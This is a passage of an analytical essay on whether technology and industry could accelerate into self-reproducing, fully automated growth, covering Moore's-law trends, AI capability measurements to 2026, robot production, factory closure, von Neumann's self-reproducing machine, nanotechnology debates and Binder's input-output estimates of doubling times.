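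Defenders of the chart have extended it by adding newer kinds of chip. *122 years of Moore's Law Tesla AI update* (2021), a blog post with one such version, treats custom chips for neural networks as the natural next step and recommends planning for another 20 years of the same trend. Kurzweil's theory does predict that newer kinds of hardware will take over from older ones. But the newer points are graphics processors and AI chips, which repeat the same simple calculation very quickly and are much less useful for ordinary software. Some of the continued growth therefore comes from switching to machines that do a narrower range of work.

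Computing is also the technology that kept improving, which is one reason people study it. The speed of passenger aircraft rose about tenfold between the 1910s and the late 1950s. Supersonic flight then arrived on schedule, but it was too expensive, and airliners today fly at about the speed of the first large passenger jets. Kurzweil's other examples, such as DNA sequencing, computer memory and communications, are mostly information technologies too.

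Even in computing, the results people get from machines may improve more slowly than the machines themselves. Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten uses chess as an example in a post reproduced in Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018). Chess programs' Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, rose in nearly a straight line for over 30 years, while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. In a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2018), he adds that machine design may well have the same diminishing returns, which would undermine Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

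The comparison depends on the scale, though. A player who is 100 Elo points stronger than an opponent should win 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. At 200 points the odds are about 3 to 1, and at 400 they are 10 to 1. So linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. The feedback loop depends on how much an improvement helps with the next round of design or manufacture. Winning at chess doesn't help with either, so neither scale is the correct one for judging acceleration.

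### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil also makes the much broader claim that change has been speeding up since life began. By his account, the first steps of evolution took billions of years, the main events of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* emerged over hundreds of thousands. The later steps were technological. Stone blades and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, a major change around AD 1000 took a century or two, and by 2001 one took a few years. He charts milestones like these by plotting how long ago each happened against the time until the next. With both axes logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line heading down towards the present.

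But somebody has to choose the milestones, and people know more about the recent past and divide it more finely. That habit alone can produce the line. If someone lists one important event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10, the gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes whatever the events were. The line also leads to the date when the person made the list, so someone with the same habits in 1900 would have found history converging on 1900.

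Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by plotting fifteen lists of key events from different sources, which showed a similar trend. That answers the charge that he picked the events to suit his theory, but all fifteen lists could still favor recent events, since people compiled them from a modern point of view. A better test would count events by the same rule in every century, or compare lists drawn up in different centuries.

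Critics have also used counts of events to argue against acceleration, and their counts have the same problem. The physicist Jonathan Huebner divided the number of important innovations in a published chronology by world population and concluded that the rate peaked in the nineteenth century. His result depends on which innovations the chronology's editors considered important. It also measures innovation per person, which could fall while the total rose. Milestone counts from either side deserve little weight compared with data on prices and output.

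### Intel and its own chips

If better machines help to build better machines, the feedback loop should already be running somewhere. The software engineer Ramez Naam made this argument in 2010, and Vinding quotes it at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Intel's engineers design processors on computers that contain Intel's processors, so each generation of chips helps design the next. Naam says this loop has changed people's lives but hasn't led to runaway growth. Google and Intel both grew more slowly, in percentage terms, as they got larger, and he concludes that other forces usually slow a positive feedback loop. Vinding adds that such companies depend on the rest of the world economy. Hardware production and energy would soon limit progress if a million times as many agents worked on improving software.

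Naam's growth figures are for companies, and a company's growth can slow because it has run out of new customers. Intel's chips kept improving at a fairly steady exponential rate while its revenue growth slowed, so the example is weak evidence that the technology slowed. It is still good evidence that a real design loop can run for decades without speeding up, even when research effort rises steeply.

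Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, had answered a similar argument two years earlier. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) he says that Intel's loop was weak because its computers got faster while its most important part, the engineers' brains, ran at the same speed throughout. In a strong loop, each gain would raise the rate of further gains, as it does for an investor who keeps reinvesting the interest. If the engineers were themselves software running on the newest chips, and each doubling of speed took them 18 months of their own time, the first doubling would take 18 months of ordinary time, the second nine and the third four and a half. Infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky stresses that this illustration is not remotely realistic.

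He also proposes a test in which Intel's engineers get computers from ten years earlier, or sealed computers from ten years in the future, to see how much the pace of progress changes. He guessed that a generation might take 17 or 19 months instead of 18. A large change would mean that computers were already a strong part of the loop, and that something like Naam's brakes was keeping the pace steady. If the pace hardly changed, the fixed human contribution would be a better explanation.

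Nobody can run that experiment, but a former Intel employee disputed the guess in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He wrote that more computing power led to faster progress and that the relation was probably close to linear. He thought that chip design cycles might run hundreds of times faster on computers from ten years ahead. But the manufacturing process sets the number of transistors on a chip, and developing that process needs physical experiments that faster computers would not speed up much, so he left their effect on manufacturing uncertain. His figures are informal estimates, but he had worked at Intel. Yudkowsky had not, and he conceded that he hadn't known how much Intel relied on physical simulation.

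A rough version of the test came around 2005, when processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly. The former employee had said that Intel couldn't easily make up for this with more processors, so if progress had depended closely on the speed of a single processor, it should have slowed soon afterwards. Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years for roughly another decade. This favours Yudkowsky's guess but is far from decisive, because engineers also adapted their software to use many processors at once and companies spent more on research.

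Another commenter objected that giving better computers to Intel alone is too narrow a test, because it misses how Intel's chips help the people elsewhere who write its software and build its equipment. A cleaner test may come from the chip industry as AI takes over more design work. If the time between generations shrinks while budgets and the number of human engineers stay about the same, people were limiting the pace. If machines do most of the work and generations still take as long as before, Naam and Vinding have the better explanation.

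### AI and robots up to 2026

The clearest recent acceleration is in AI. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes successfully half the time. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months, which is still much shorter than the doubling time since 2019.

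METR's measurements can't show whether the doubling time is still shrinking. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more capable models. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. The pace has stayed close to that since, and the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The index therefore shows one clear increase in speed followed by steady progress, although, as with Elo ratings, it is hard to say what an extra point is worth.

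Spending on AI chips and data centres also rose enormously over these years. Some of the faster progress comes from this spending, as in Kurzweil's second model, and some may come from a feedback loop, because AI systems now do part of AI research.

Growth in the number of robots has shown no comparable change of pace. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026), the number of industrial robots in use rose by 9% in 2025, a rate that would double it in about eight years. The federation also says the number has more than doubled in seven years, so the latest increase is a little below the recent average. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja* (2026), a Romanian news report on the same figures, gives a total of nearly 5.08 million robots and 603,000 new installations. The total rose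 by about 420,000, which implies that roughly three in ten of the new robots replaced old ones.

Humanoid robots, which might eventually do a wider range of factory work, are still rare. DCNews reports that manufacturers sold only about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025. Buyers wanted many of these to produce training data for AI models, and carmakers that are testing humanoids typically have fewer than ten each. Bank of America forecasts shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030.

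Faster progress in AI has not yet sped up physical production, for ordinary reasons. METR's tasks are mostly software work, where a system that succeeds half the time can be very useful to a programmer who checks the results, but a welding station that fails half the time is useless. Software also spreads in months, while installing as many robots as factories already have would take more than eight years at the 2025 rate, so even a much better robot would take years to change the average robot in use. Design is also a small part of what most goods cost. If it accounts for 5% of the price of a washing machine, free design would make the machine at most 5% cheaper until it also led to better ways of making the steel, the motor and the factory.

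The International Federation of Robotics says that AI is also making robots more capable, and that easier programming and integration are making them cheaper to put to work. Even so, the federation expects annual installations to grow by about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

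## What an industry needs to reproduce itself

Robots did part of the work of making the industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. People did the rest, and they also ran the mines, steelworks and chip plants that supplied the robot makers. An industry that reproduced itself would have to do all of this work without people. Its closure is a measure of how close it comes to supplying everything it needs.

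*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, divides closure into matter, energy and information. An electric motor is a useful example of what these involve, because almost every machine in an automated factory contains at least one.

The industry first needs the right materials: iron for the motor's core, copper for its windings, rare-earth metals for strong magnets and resin for insulation. Refining them takes energy, as does every later step, so the power supply has to grow along with the factories. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, describes a lunar design in which each factory unit makes its ordinary products and also enough solar equipment to power its copies.

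The parts also have to be made. Wire-drawing machines make the windings, presses stamp the core from thin steel sheet, and grinders finish the bearing balls. Those machines also have parts, including motors. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a more recent engineering paper, therefore counts a factory as fully closed only if it can also make all the tools that make its parts.

Something then has to assemble the motor, install it and replace it when it fails. In a factory with 10,000 parts that last ten years on average, nearly three fail every day. Finally, the industry needs computers and software to schedule the work and detect bad batches of bearings. This control is the easiest part to bring in from outside, because a radio link can carry it and copying a program costs almost nothing.

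The industry also has to make enough of each part, quickly enough. Fixing one shortage often creates another, because each new machine requires new kinds of parts. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the list of parts ends only if each part on it adds, on average, fewer than one new part. If the average is 0.5, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000. At 0.9 it grows to 10,000, and at one or more it never ends.

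Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, two engineers whose argument the NASA report repeats, reasoned that the list must end because existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of parts. That is true, but the list could still be enormous. The world economy already makes all its own machines, with people's help, and nobody knows how much smaller a self-sufficient set of machines could be. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge this.

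### The last few per cent

A system that makes 95% of what it needs sounds nearly self-sufficient. But the missing 5% can set the pace for everything else.

Suppose that a 100-tonne factory complex can double every year, but has to import 5% of the weight of each copy, and that outside suppliers can send at most 100 tonnes a year. The first doubling needs 5 tonnes of imports, the second 10 and the fifth 80. The sixth would need 160, which is more than the suppliers can send. From then on, 100 tonnes of imports allow 2,000 tonnes of new machinery a year, however large the complex becomes. Exponential growth has turned into growth by a fixed amount. The same calculation for other shares gives these results:

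| Share of each copy that the complex imports | Years of doubling before imports run short | Size after 20 years, in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 17,600 |
| 5% | 5 | 33,200 |
| 1% | 7 | 142,800 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.1 million |
| None | No limit from imports | 105 million |

Halving the imported share lets the industry double only about once more. Going from 90% to 95% closure therefore gains about as much as going from 98% to 99%. Going from 99.9% to 100% removes the ceiling. The ceiling also rises if the outside supply grows.

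This ceiling may be a long way off for a complex that can buy from the rest of the world. If it starts by using a thousandth of the world's bearings, it can double about ten times before it needs all of them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a similar argument about labour. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers replaced by machines elsewhere could move into that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. Binder expects the remaining tasks to be automated by then. His arithmetic is right if the workers can learn the job, but twentyfold growth is only a little over four doublings, so his conclusion depends heavily on the automation happening in time.

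Weight can also be a misleading measure. Chips are a tiny part of a robot's weight but a much larger part of its cost, and the plants that make them are among the hardest to copy. Counting kilograms makes sense on the Moon, where freight is the main expense, but on Earth it matters more whether the suppliers of the missing parts can expand.

### Von Neumann's machine and its instructions

It isn't obvious that a machine can build a copy of itself. To do so, it needs a complete description of itself. If that description is part of the machine, the description seems to have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. John von Neumann found a way round this problem in the late 1940s. His lectures on the subject appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

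His machine has three units and a tape. The constructor reads a description of any machine from a tape and builds it from the parts around it. The copier duplicates tapes without interpreting them, and the controller runs the other two units in turn. Suppose the tape describes all three units. The copier duplicates it, the constructor uses one copy to build three new units, and the controller attaches another copy to the new machine and releases it. If the copier makes one more tape for the parent to keep, both machines can start again.

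The endless regress disappears because the machine uses the tape in two ways, first as a pattern to copy and then as instructions to follow. The tape therefore has to describe the machine but not itself. Biologists discovered a few years later that living cells use DNA in much the same way.

Keeping the instructions separate from the constructor also makes improvement easier. If someone adds a fourth unit to the description, perhaps a better machine tool, the next machine and all its descendants will include it, and nobody has to redesign the constructor. In an automated industry, better designs could reach the next round of factories in the same way, as long as the existing machines could make the new parts.

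Von Neumann showed how a machine could be organised to reproduce itself, but he left most of the engineering aside. His machine floats among an unlimited supply of finished parts, and he postponed the question of fuel. He admitted that by taking the parts as given he had thrown out half of the problem, and "it may be the more important half". *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, adds that his design cannot maintain itself, so damage could easily stop it.

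He did think about errors elsewhere in the lectures. The computers of his day stopped at the first error so that an engineer could find it, and he said that anything as complex as a living organism would not run for a millisecond if it worked that way. Bodies keep working while they isolate or repair damage, and a factory without people would have to do the same.

### NASA's lunar factory

Over ten weeks in the summer of 1980, the scientists and engineers in the NASA study worked on the mining, power and manufacturing that von Neumann had set aside. They proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon. It would take a year to unpack, and would then produce 100 tonnes of its own components each year, enough for one copy.

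Mining robots would bring in lunar soil, and paving robots would melt some of it with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Chemical plants would extract the useful elements, a fabrication section would turn them into parts, and robots would assemble the parts into machines under a roof of solar cells. The whole seed would be 120 metres across.

The study's best-known figure, a one-year replication time, was an assumption. Freitas and Zachary (1981) explain that the designers chose a mass of 100 tonnes and a replication time of one year as trial values. A hundred tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. It was also between earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for partly self-replicating lunar factories and 433 tonnes for a self-reproducing space probe. The designers then listed the equipment the factory would need, which totalled 63 to 146 tonnes, though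 Freitas and Zachary call the values for individual components "only crude estimates". The exercise shows that one year was not obviously absurd, but it does not show that a factory could replicate itself in that time.

The closure range of 90% to 96% that the study quotes comes from earlier work on space factories that would make other products, not copies of themselves. The study's own calculation covers only chemical elements, and estimates how much soil the factory would have to process to get enough of each one.

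Lunar soil in the study's data is 13.2% iron but only 0.0014% copper, and the calculation assumes that processing recovers 93% of each. If a kilogram of machinery were half iron, the factory would need about 4 kg of soil to supply the iron. If the machinery were 1% copper, supplying the copper would take about 750 kg, so the rarest ingredient determines how much soil the factory has to dig.

The study's design uses 18 elements and would need 45 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery for complete closure. With the mix of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, it would need 2,984 kg. A 100-tonne copy would therefore take 4,500 tonnes of soil with the first mix and almost 300,000 tonnes with the second. In each case the designers examined, however, 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery was enough for more than 90% closure. They concluded that it might be cheaper to import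 the last 5% to 10% from Earth as "vitamins", such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. This would work well for the first few copies, but a thousand copies would need 5,000 to 10,000 tonnes of imports.

Having all the elements is also far from having all the parts. Sand contains most of what a chip is made of, but turning it into a chip is difficult. The engineer Gregory Chirikjian later designed a lunar system without chips. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, its robots would use relays and vacuum tubes, which are bulky but much easier to make from lunar materials. He gained closure by giving up most of the computing power, which an automated factory that has to see and adapt could hardly do without.

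Nobody has built the lunar factory or a large part of it. A design study by the defence company General Dynamics (abstract in Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible*) noted over twenty years later that nobody had made a large-scale attempt to develop self-replicating machines even as far as a demonstration.

### A printer that prints printers

RepRap, the best-known machine that makes some of its own parts, is much simpler. It is a desktop 3D printer, which builds objects from melted plastic one layer at a time. Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath started the project, and its members gave the designs away so that owners could print parts for more printers.

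The first version of the RepRap 3D printer could make 48% of its own parts, according to *Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*. That figure counts parts rather than weight or cost, and excludes fasteners. The same work estimated that design changes could raise it to 67%, and new tool heads for resin, conductive alloy and flexible plastic to 94%. The project's website gives a figure of 70%, and says future versions will make their own circuitry but not their chips.

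RepRap also can't make its motors, its steel rods or the heater that melts the plastic, and it can't assemble anything. Counting parts overstates how much of itself RepRap can make, because a plastic bracket counts for as much as a motor.

Even so, the printers multiplied quickly. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, estimated that there were about 4,500 of them after two and a half years. Reaching that number from one machine takes about twelve doublings, or one every two and a half months. But people assembled the printers, and existing factories supplied the motors and chips. The project needed too few of these parts to come near the limits of supply. The factory complex in the first rows of the table was in much the same position before its imports ran out.

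Commercial firms took up the idea, and the Czech company Prusa Research has used hundreds of its own printers to make parts for new ones. Ordinary factories now make many other printers using moulded plastic parts. A moulding machine can make a part in seconds that would take a printer hours, so a machine that can copy its own parts is not necessarily the cheapest way to make them.

### Why the unit is a network of factories

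Forethought expects that in a self-reproducing industry, many machines in a set of factories would make the parts for one another, so that only the whole set could copy itself. It considers a robot that builds another robot, which is how people often picture such an industry, unlikely.

The reason is mostly scale. Binder notes that a humanoid robot uses roughly the same kinds of parts as a car: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. A bearing plant or a steelworks can supply thousands of robot factories, but would be far too expensive to build for just one. The US government's tables of what industries buy from each other cover 402 industries, and a robot depends directly or indirectly on a large share of them.

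Taken together, the world's industries already supply one another with practically everything except labour. The most important gap in closure on Earth is therefore the work people do, and it exists in every industry in the chain. A robot factory with no workers would still depend on miners, lorry drivers and maintenance crews elsewhere, so automating the final assembly of robots might do little to close the gap.

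### Factories that build robots

The Japanese company FANUC has been using robots to make robots for longer than almost anyone. In 1980 it announced a plant near Lake Yamanaka where robots would build other robots "virtually without human intervention", as Freitas and Zachary reported. FANUC expected 100 supervisory staff to produce about $70 million worth of goods in the first year, and 200 people to produce $300 million worth a year after five years. In practice, according to accounts from the early 1980s, machine tools cut parts overnight with almost nobody present, but people did most of the assembly by day.

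FANUC later went further. Since the early 2000s the trade press has repeated a claim that its robots can build about 50 robots a day and run unsupervised for up to 30 days. That would be about 18,000 robots a year, or 3% of those that factories worldwide installed in 2025. FANUC's total output is several times higher, but the claim about unsupervised running doesn't apply to all of it. People still design the robots, maintain the equipment and deal with faults, and they do much of the fiddly cable fitting in robot factories. Even a month of unsupervised running in one building depends on deliveries from suppliers who employ many workers.

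The Swiss company ABB opened a factory in Shanghai in 2022 where robots help to make robots. The most important figure here would be the share of the labour in a finished robot, including its suppliers' labour, that machines now do, but ABB has not published it.

Humanoid robots are much further behind. Several American companies have said that their humanoids will help to build more humanoids:

- Agility Robotics announced a factory in 2023 with a planned capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year, and said that its robots would move containers there.
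- Apptronik and the manufacturer Jabil announced in February 2025 that newly built robots would do jobs such as sorting, delivering parts to the line and some assembly.
- Figure announced a production line in March 2025 that could make up to 12,000 robots a year, and said that its humanoids would work on it.

These are capacities and intentions, and the jobs the companies describe are mostly carrying and sorting. Each of the two planned capacities exceeds the roughly 7,000 humanoids that all manufacturers together sold for such work in 2025. Binder says that the Chinese company Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500, and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. These prices don't indicate how much of a robot other robots could build.

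In 2026, robots build parts of robots, and some production lines can run for long periods without people. But the evidence doesn't show a production chain from ore to finished robot that runs without human labour, or anything close to one.

### Machines that other machines can make

In *Toward deep automation*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that machines will come to make most machines because designers will fit each machine to the manufacturing processes available. He thinks humanoids are the wrong approach, since imitating human hands would be slow and expensive. He gives the example of a robotic hand that cost €110,000, roughly half the price of its weight in gold.

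There are two ways to make a product that takes 1,000 separate motions. A thousand general-purpose robots could each make the whole product, or the product could pass along a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each perform one motion. If everything moved at the same speed, both arrangements would produce the same amount. But Drexler supposes that a single-motion device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, which gives the chain 1,000 times the output for the same money. His numbers are illustrative, but most mass production already uses chains of specialized machines.

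Somebody still has to design the 1,000 devices, however, and each new product needs a different set. Drexler expects AI to take over that design work. Computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers can already make one-off parts with little labour, as long as the designer keeps to shapes they can produce. Drexler cites a Chinese company that makes a chess-playing robot. Its head said that the arm would have pushed the robot's price up to about $40,000, but that AI had helped to cut the arm's cost to $1,000. This is the company's own claim about a toy, but it is the kind of saving Drexler has in mind.

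Someone or something adaptable must still assemble the specialised machines. Drexler considers this less important because assembly is rare compared with the work the machines then do. That is true of a factory that runs for twenty years, but less so of an industry that doubles every year, in which half the machines are always less than a year old. His partial answer is that at very large scale, mass-producing the production machines also becomes practical. People could do the remaining assembly, but that would leave a gap in closure that grew with the industry.

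Forethought expects many of the first robots to be humanoid because existing factories suit human bodies, and expects more specialised machines to replace them later. This is compatible with Drexler's view. Humanoids can fill gaps in today's factories without a redesign, but a redesign would raise closure most. A designer who can choose the product, parts and machines together can use fewer kinds of each, much as the NASA team reduced the digging by using 18 elements instead of 84.

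### Building with molecules

Drexler is better known for a much more ambitious proposal. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the more technical *Nanosystems* (1992), he argued that very small machines could build products by guiding individual chemical reactions, so that every atom ended up in its intended place. He now calls this atomically precise manufacturing. The early version described "assemblers", tiny general-purpose devices that could copy themselves. In *Nanosystems* he moved towards a kind of desktop factory, in which chains of simple molecular machines feed small parts to larger machines.

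If this worked, it would remove much of the closure problem. Atoms of an element are practically identical, so the raw parts would not vary, and a few elements might be enough to make bearings, motors and computers. One family of processes could then replace steelworks, grinding shops and chip plants. Forethought treats nanotechnology as the third stage of an industrial explosion, after AI-directed human labour and autonomous robot factories, so the first two stages do not depend on whether Drexler is right about nanotechnology.

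Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued against the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. He said that a reaction involves several atoms at once, and that an assembler would need a "finger" to control each of them. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the tiny space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to the finger that carried it and not come off.

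Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In his designs, a tool holds one reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot on the workpiece, and ordinary chemical forces make the bond. He pointed to the ribosome as evidence that molecular machines can build to instructions. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that link amino acids into proteins in the order a genetic message specifies. They do this without fingers of Smalley's kind, and the proteins they make include those in other ribosomes.

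The two men continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes could do precise chemistry, but said that they need water, and that water-based chemistry can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. He asked what chemistry Drexler would use instead, and said that pushing two molecules together doesn't guarantee the intended reaction. Drexler answered that his factories would work without water or enzymes, and that holding molecules in the right position would prevent most unwanted reactions.

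Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was criticising a device Drexler hadn't designed. Smalley's question about chemistry was harder to answer. The ribosome shows that nature has one set of reactions for building one class of materials. Drexler needs another set for stiff, dry materials, and those reactions have to be extremely reliable. If a part takes a million steps and one step in a million goes wrong, about 37% of parts will come out perfect. If one step in a thousand goes wrong, practically none will, unless the machine can find and correct its mistakes.

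In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed whether manufacturing systems could build products molecule by molecule. It found that nobody could reliably predict the range of chemical reactions, the error rates or the speed that such systems might eventually achieve, and it recommended experiments to find out.

Experiments since the dispute began have supported parts of Drexler's case. In 2003 a group in Osaka used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another back, using mechanical force alone. In 2008 members of the same group and their colleagues wrote the letters "Si" with twelve silicon atoms at room temperature, in about an hour and a half. The tips did release the atoms, so stickiness does not always prevent this kind of assembly. But a gram of silicon contains about 2 × 10²² atoms, and at twelve atoms every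 hour and a half a single tip would never finish a useful product. That would take an immense number of tips working in parallel, and those tips would also have to be built.

Other chemists have taken a route closer to biology, which Drexler had suggested as a first step in 1981. In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a small artificial machine that joins three amino acids in a set order, though it takes many hours to do what a ribosome does in a fraction of a second. Protein designers have since created molecules shaped like axles and rotors, but have not yet turned these into a powered machine that builds things.

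The closest approach to copying came in 2017, when chemists at New York University reported small rafts of folded DNA that multiplied exponentially by serving as templates for new rafts. The chemists drove each round with changes of temperature and ultraviolet light. Like von Neumann's machine, the rafts could not make their own parts, so the chemists supplied ready-made building blocks.

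## How fast a fully automated industry could double

If an industry could supply everything it needs, including the work that people now do, its maximum growth rate would depend on how much machinery it takes to make more machinery. In 1937, von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate.

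### An economy with two industries

A hypothetical economy has no human workers and makes only machines and materials. To make one machine a year, it uses up 0.4 units of materials and needs half an installed machine. To make one unit of materials a year, it uses up 0.2 units of materials and needs one installed machine. A tenth of all installed machines wear out each year.

Suppose this economy starts with 100 machines and puts 50 of them into each industry. The 50 in machine-making make 100 machines a year, which takes 40 units of materials. The other 50 produce 50 units of materials a year and use 10 of them, leaving the 40 that machine-making uses. Of the 100 new machines, 10 replace worn-out ones and 90 add to the stock. The growth rate is therefore 0.9 a year, and the economy doubles in 0.69/0.9, or 0.77 years.

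Any other split slows growth. If 60 machines make machines and 40 make materials, a shortage of materials cuts output to 80 machines a year. If the split is reversed, a shortage of machine tools also cuts output to 80.

The calculation so far has left out labour. Suppose that each unit of yearly output in both industries also needs 0.1 of a robot, and that a robot is as hard to make as any other machine and wears out as fast. Machine-making then needs 0.6 installed machines per unit of output, and materials production needs 1.1. The economy makes half a unit of materials for every machine, so it needs 0.6 + 0.55 = 1.15 installed machines for each machine it makes in a year. Yearly machine output is therefore 1/1.15, or 87%, of the stock. After wear, the stock grows at a rate of 0.77 a year and doubles in 0.90 years, less than seven weeks longer than when labour is left out.

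The same calculation works for any number of industries. Let $x$ be the list of their outputs. Then

$$x = Ax + Rx + gBx$$

where $Ax$ is what the industries use up in production, $Rx$ is what replaces worn-out capital, and $Bx$ is the capital they have installed, so that $gBx$ is the new capital they need in order to grow at rate $g$. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of $g$ at which the outputs exactly cover all three uses. Mathematicians call this an eigenvalue problem, and a computer can solve it for 400 industries almost as easily as for two.

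QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* explains that the theory assumes every activity uses up something and the economy produces every good it uses. The second assumption amounts to complete closure. Von Neumann also showed that the growth rate in such an economy is an interest rate: there are prices at which no activity earns more than that rate, and any good in surplus is free. In the example with robots, investors could earn about 77% a year. Opening a factory a month late, which hardly matters at today's interest rates, would cost its owners about 6% of the money they had tied up in it.

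### Binder's calculation for the United States

Damon Binder applies this method to American industry in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the 398-industry version of the government's 2017 input-output tables and official estimates of how much capital each industry holds and how fast that capital wears out. He assumes that machines do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay the same.

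Binder gets a growth rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling every 1.1 years, if labour is free and factories keep their present hours. A cruder model of 18 rich countries gives comparable rates. The real economy grows far more slowly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Binder explains that Americans therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

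The result depends heavily on how many hours the machines run. A Census Bureau survey gives the output that each manufacturing industry could reach if it used its present shifts fully, and the output it could reach in a national emergency, with round-the-clock staffing and stops only for maintenance and similar needs. Binder adds a theoretical maximum in which no machine ever stops. He expects an automated economy to fall between the emergency and continuous cases, because robots could do maintenance faster than people but cutting tools would still wear out. His growth rates per year, as he adds one cost after another, are:

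| Costs included so far | Present hours | Present shifts, fully used | Emergency hours | Continuous running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Dearer mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

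Counting every factor except consumption, the economy would double in 1.2 years at emergency hours and in 9 months if it ran continuously. If people consume part of the output, those times rise to about 2.2 years and 1.2 years. These doubling times are for physical output and don't translate into GDP growth, because goods that machines made in ever larger quantities would become very cheap.

Robots and computing make surprisingly little difference to the doubling time. Binder prices a robot body at $30,000. If it works nearly every hour of the year and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. He bases the robot's computing needs on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's rough estimate of how much computing would match a human brain. On that estimate, one server with eight AI chips could replace more than a hundred workers,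 partly because people work only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours.

Both prices could be badly wrong. Carlsmith's plausible range covers a factor of 10,000, and Binder says humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so he repeats the calculation with robots and computing ten times as expensive. For robots, that is close to today's price. At emergency hours, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from about 0.9 years to 1.5. In a later article, Binder says a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly, which understates the effect in his own table. Even at the higher prices, the economy would grow far faster than any does today.

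In an economy growing at its maximum rate, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% in America today, and construction would rise from under 5% to nearly 20%. Robots and data centres together would account for only about 2%. Most of the effort would go into buildings, machine tools and metal, much as it does in the two-industry economy.

An industry-wide average can hide a bottleneck, though. The tables treat semiconductors as a single industry, but the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that only one company makes. If that company could not double its output every year, the supply of advanced computing would grow more slowly than the model predicts, even though chips are a small part of the economy.

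### Mines, fuel and building sites

Rapid growth would force miners to use poorer deposits. When ore contains half as much metal, miners must dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, which takes more machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests this by raising the capital that each kind of mine needs. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much, the growth rate at emergency hours would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. Binder expects these mines to need two or three times as much capital after the first several doublings, and iron mines about 50% more. Manufacturers could also substitute cheaper metals. Aluminium conducts electricity less well than copper, but it is light and abundant, and most overhead power lines already use it.

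Fuel is a much bigger problem. If oil and gas extraction needed ten times as much capital, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.41. People have already extracted roughly half of all recoverable oil, and Binder calculates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

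He therefore also models an economy that runs entirely on electricity. At costs projected for 2030, it grows at a rate of 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage would not power factories through the night, so the solar figure is probably too high.

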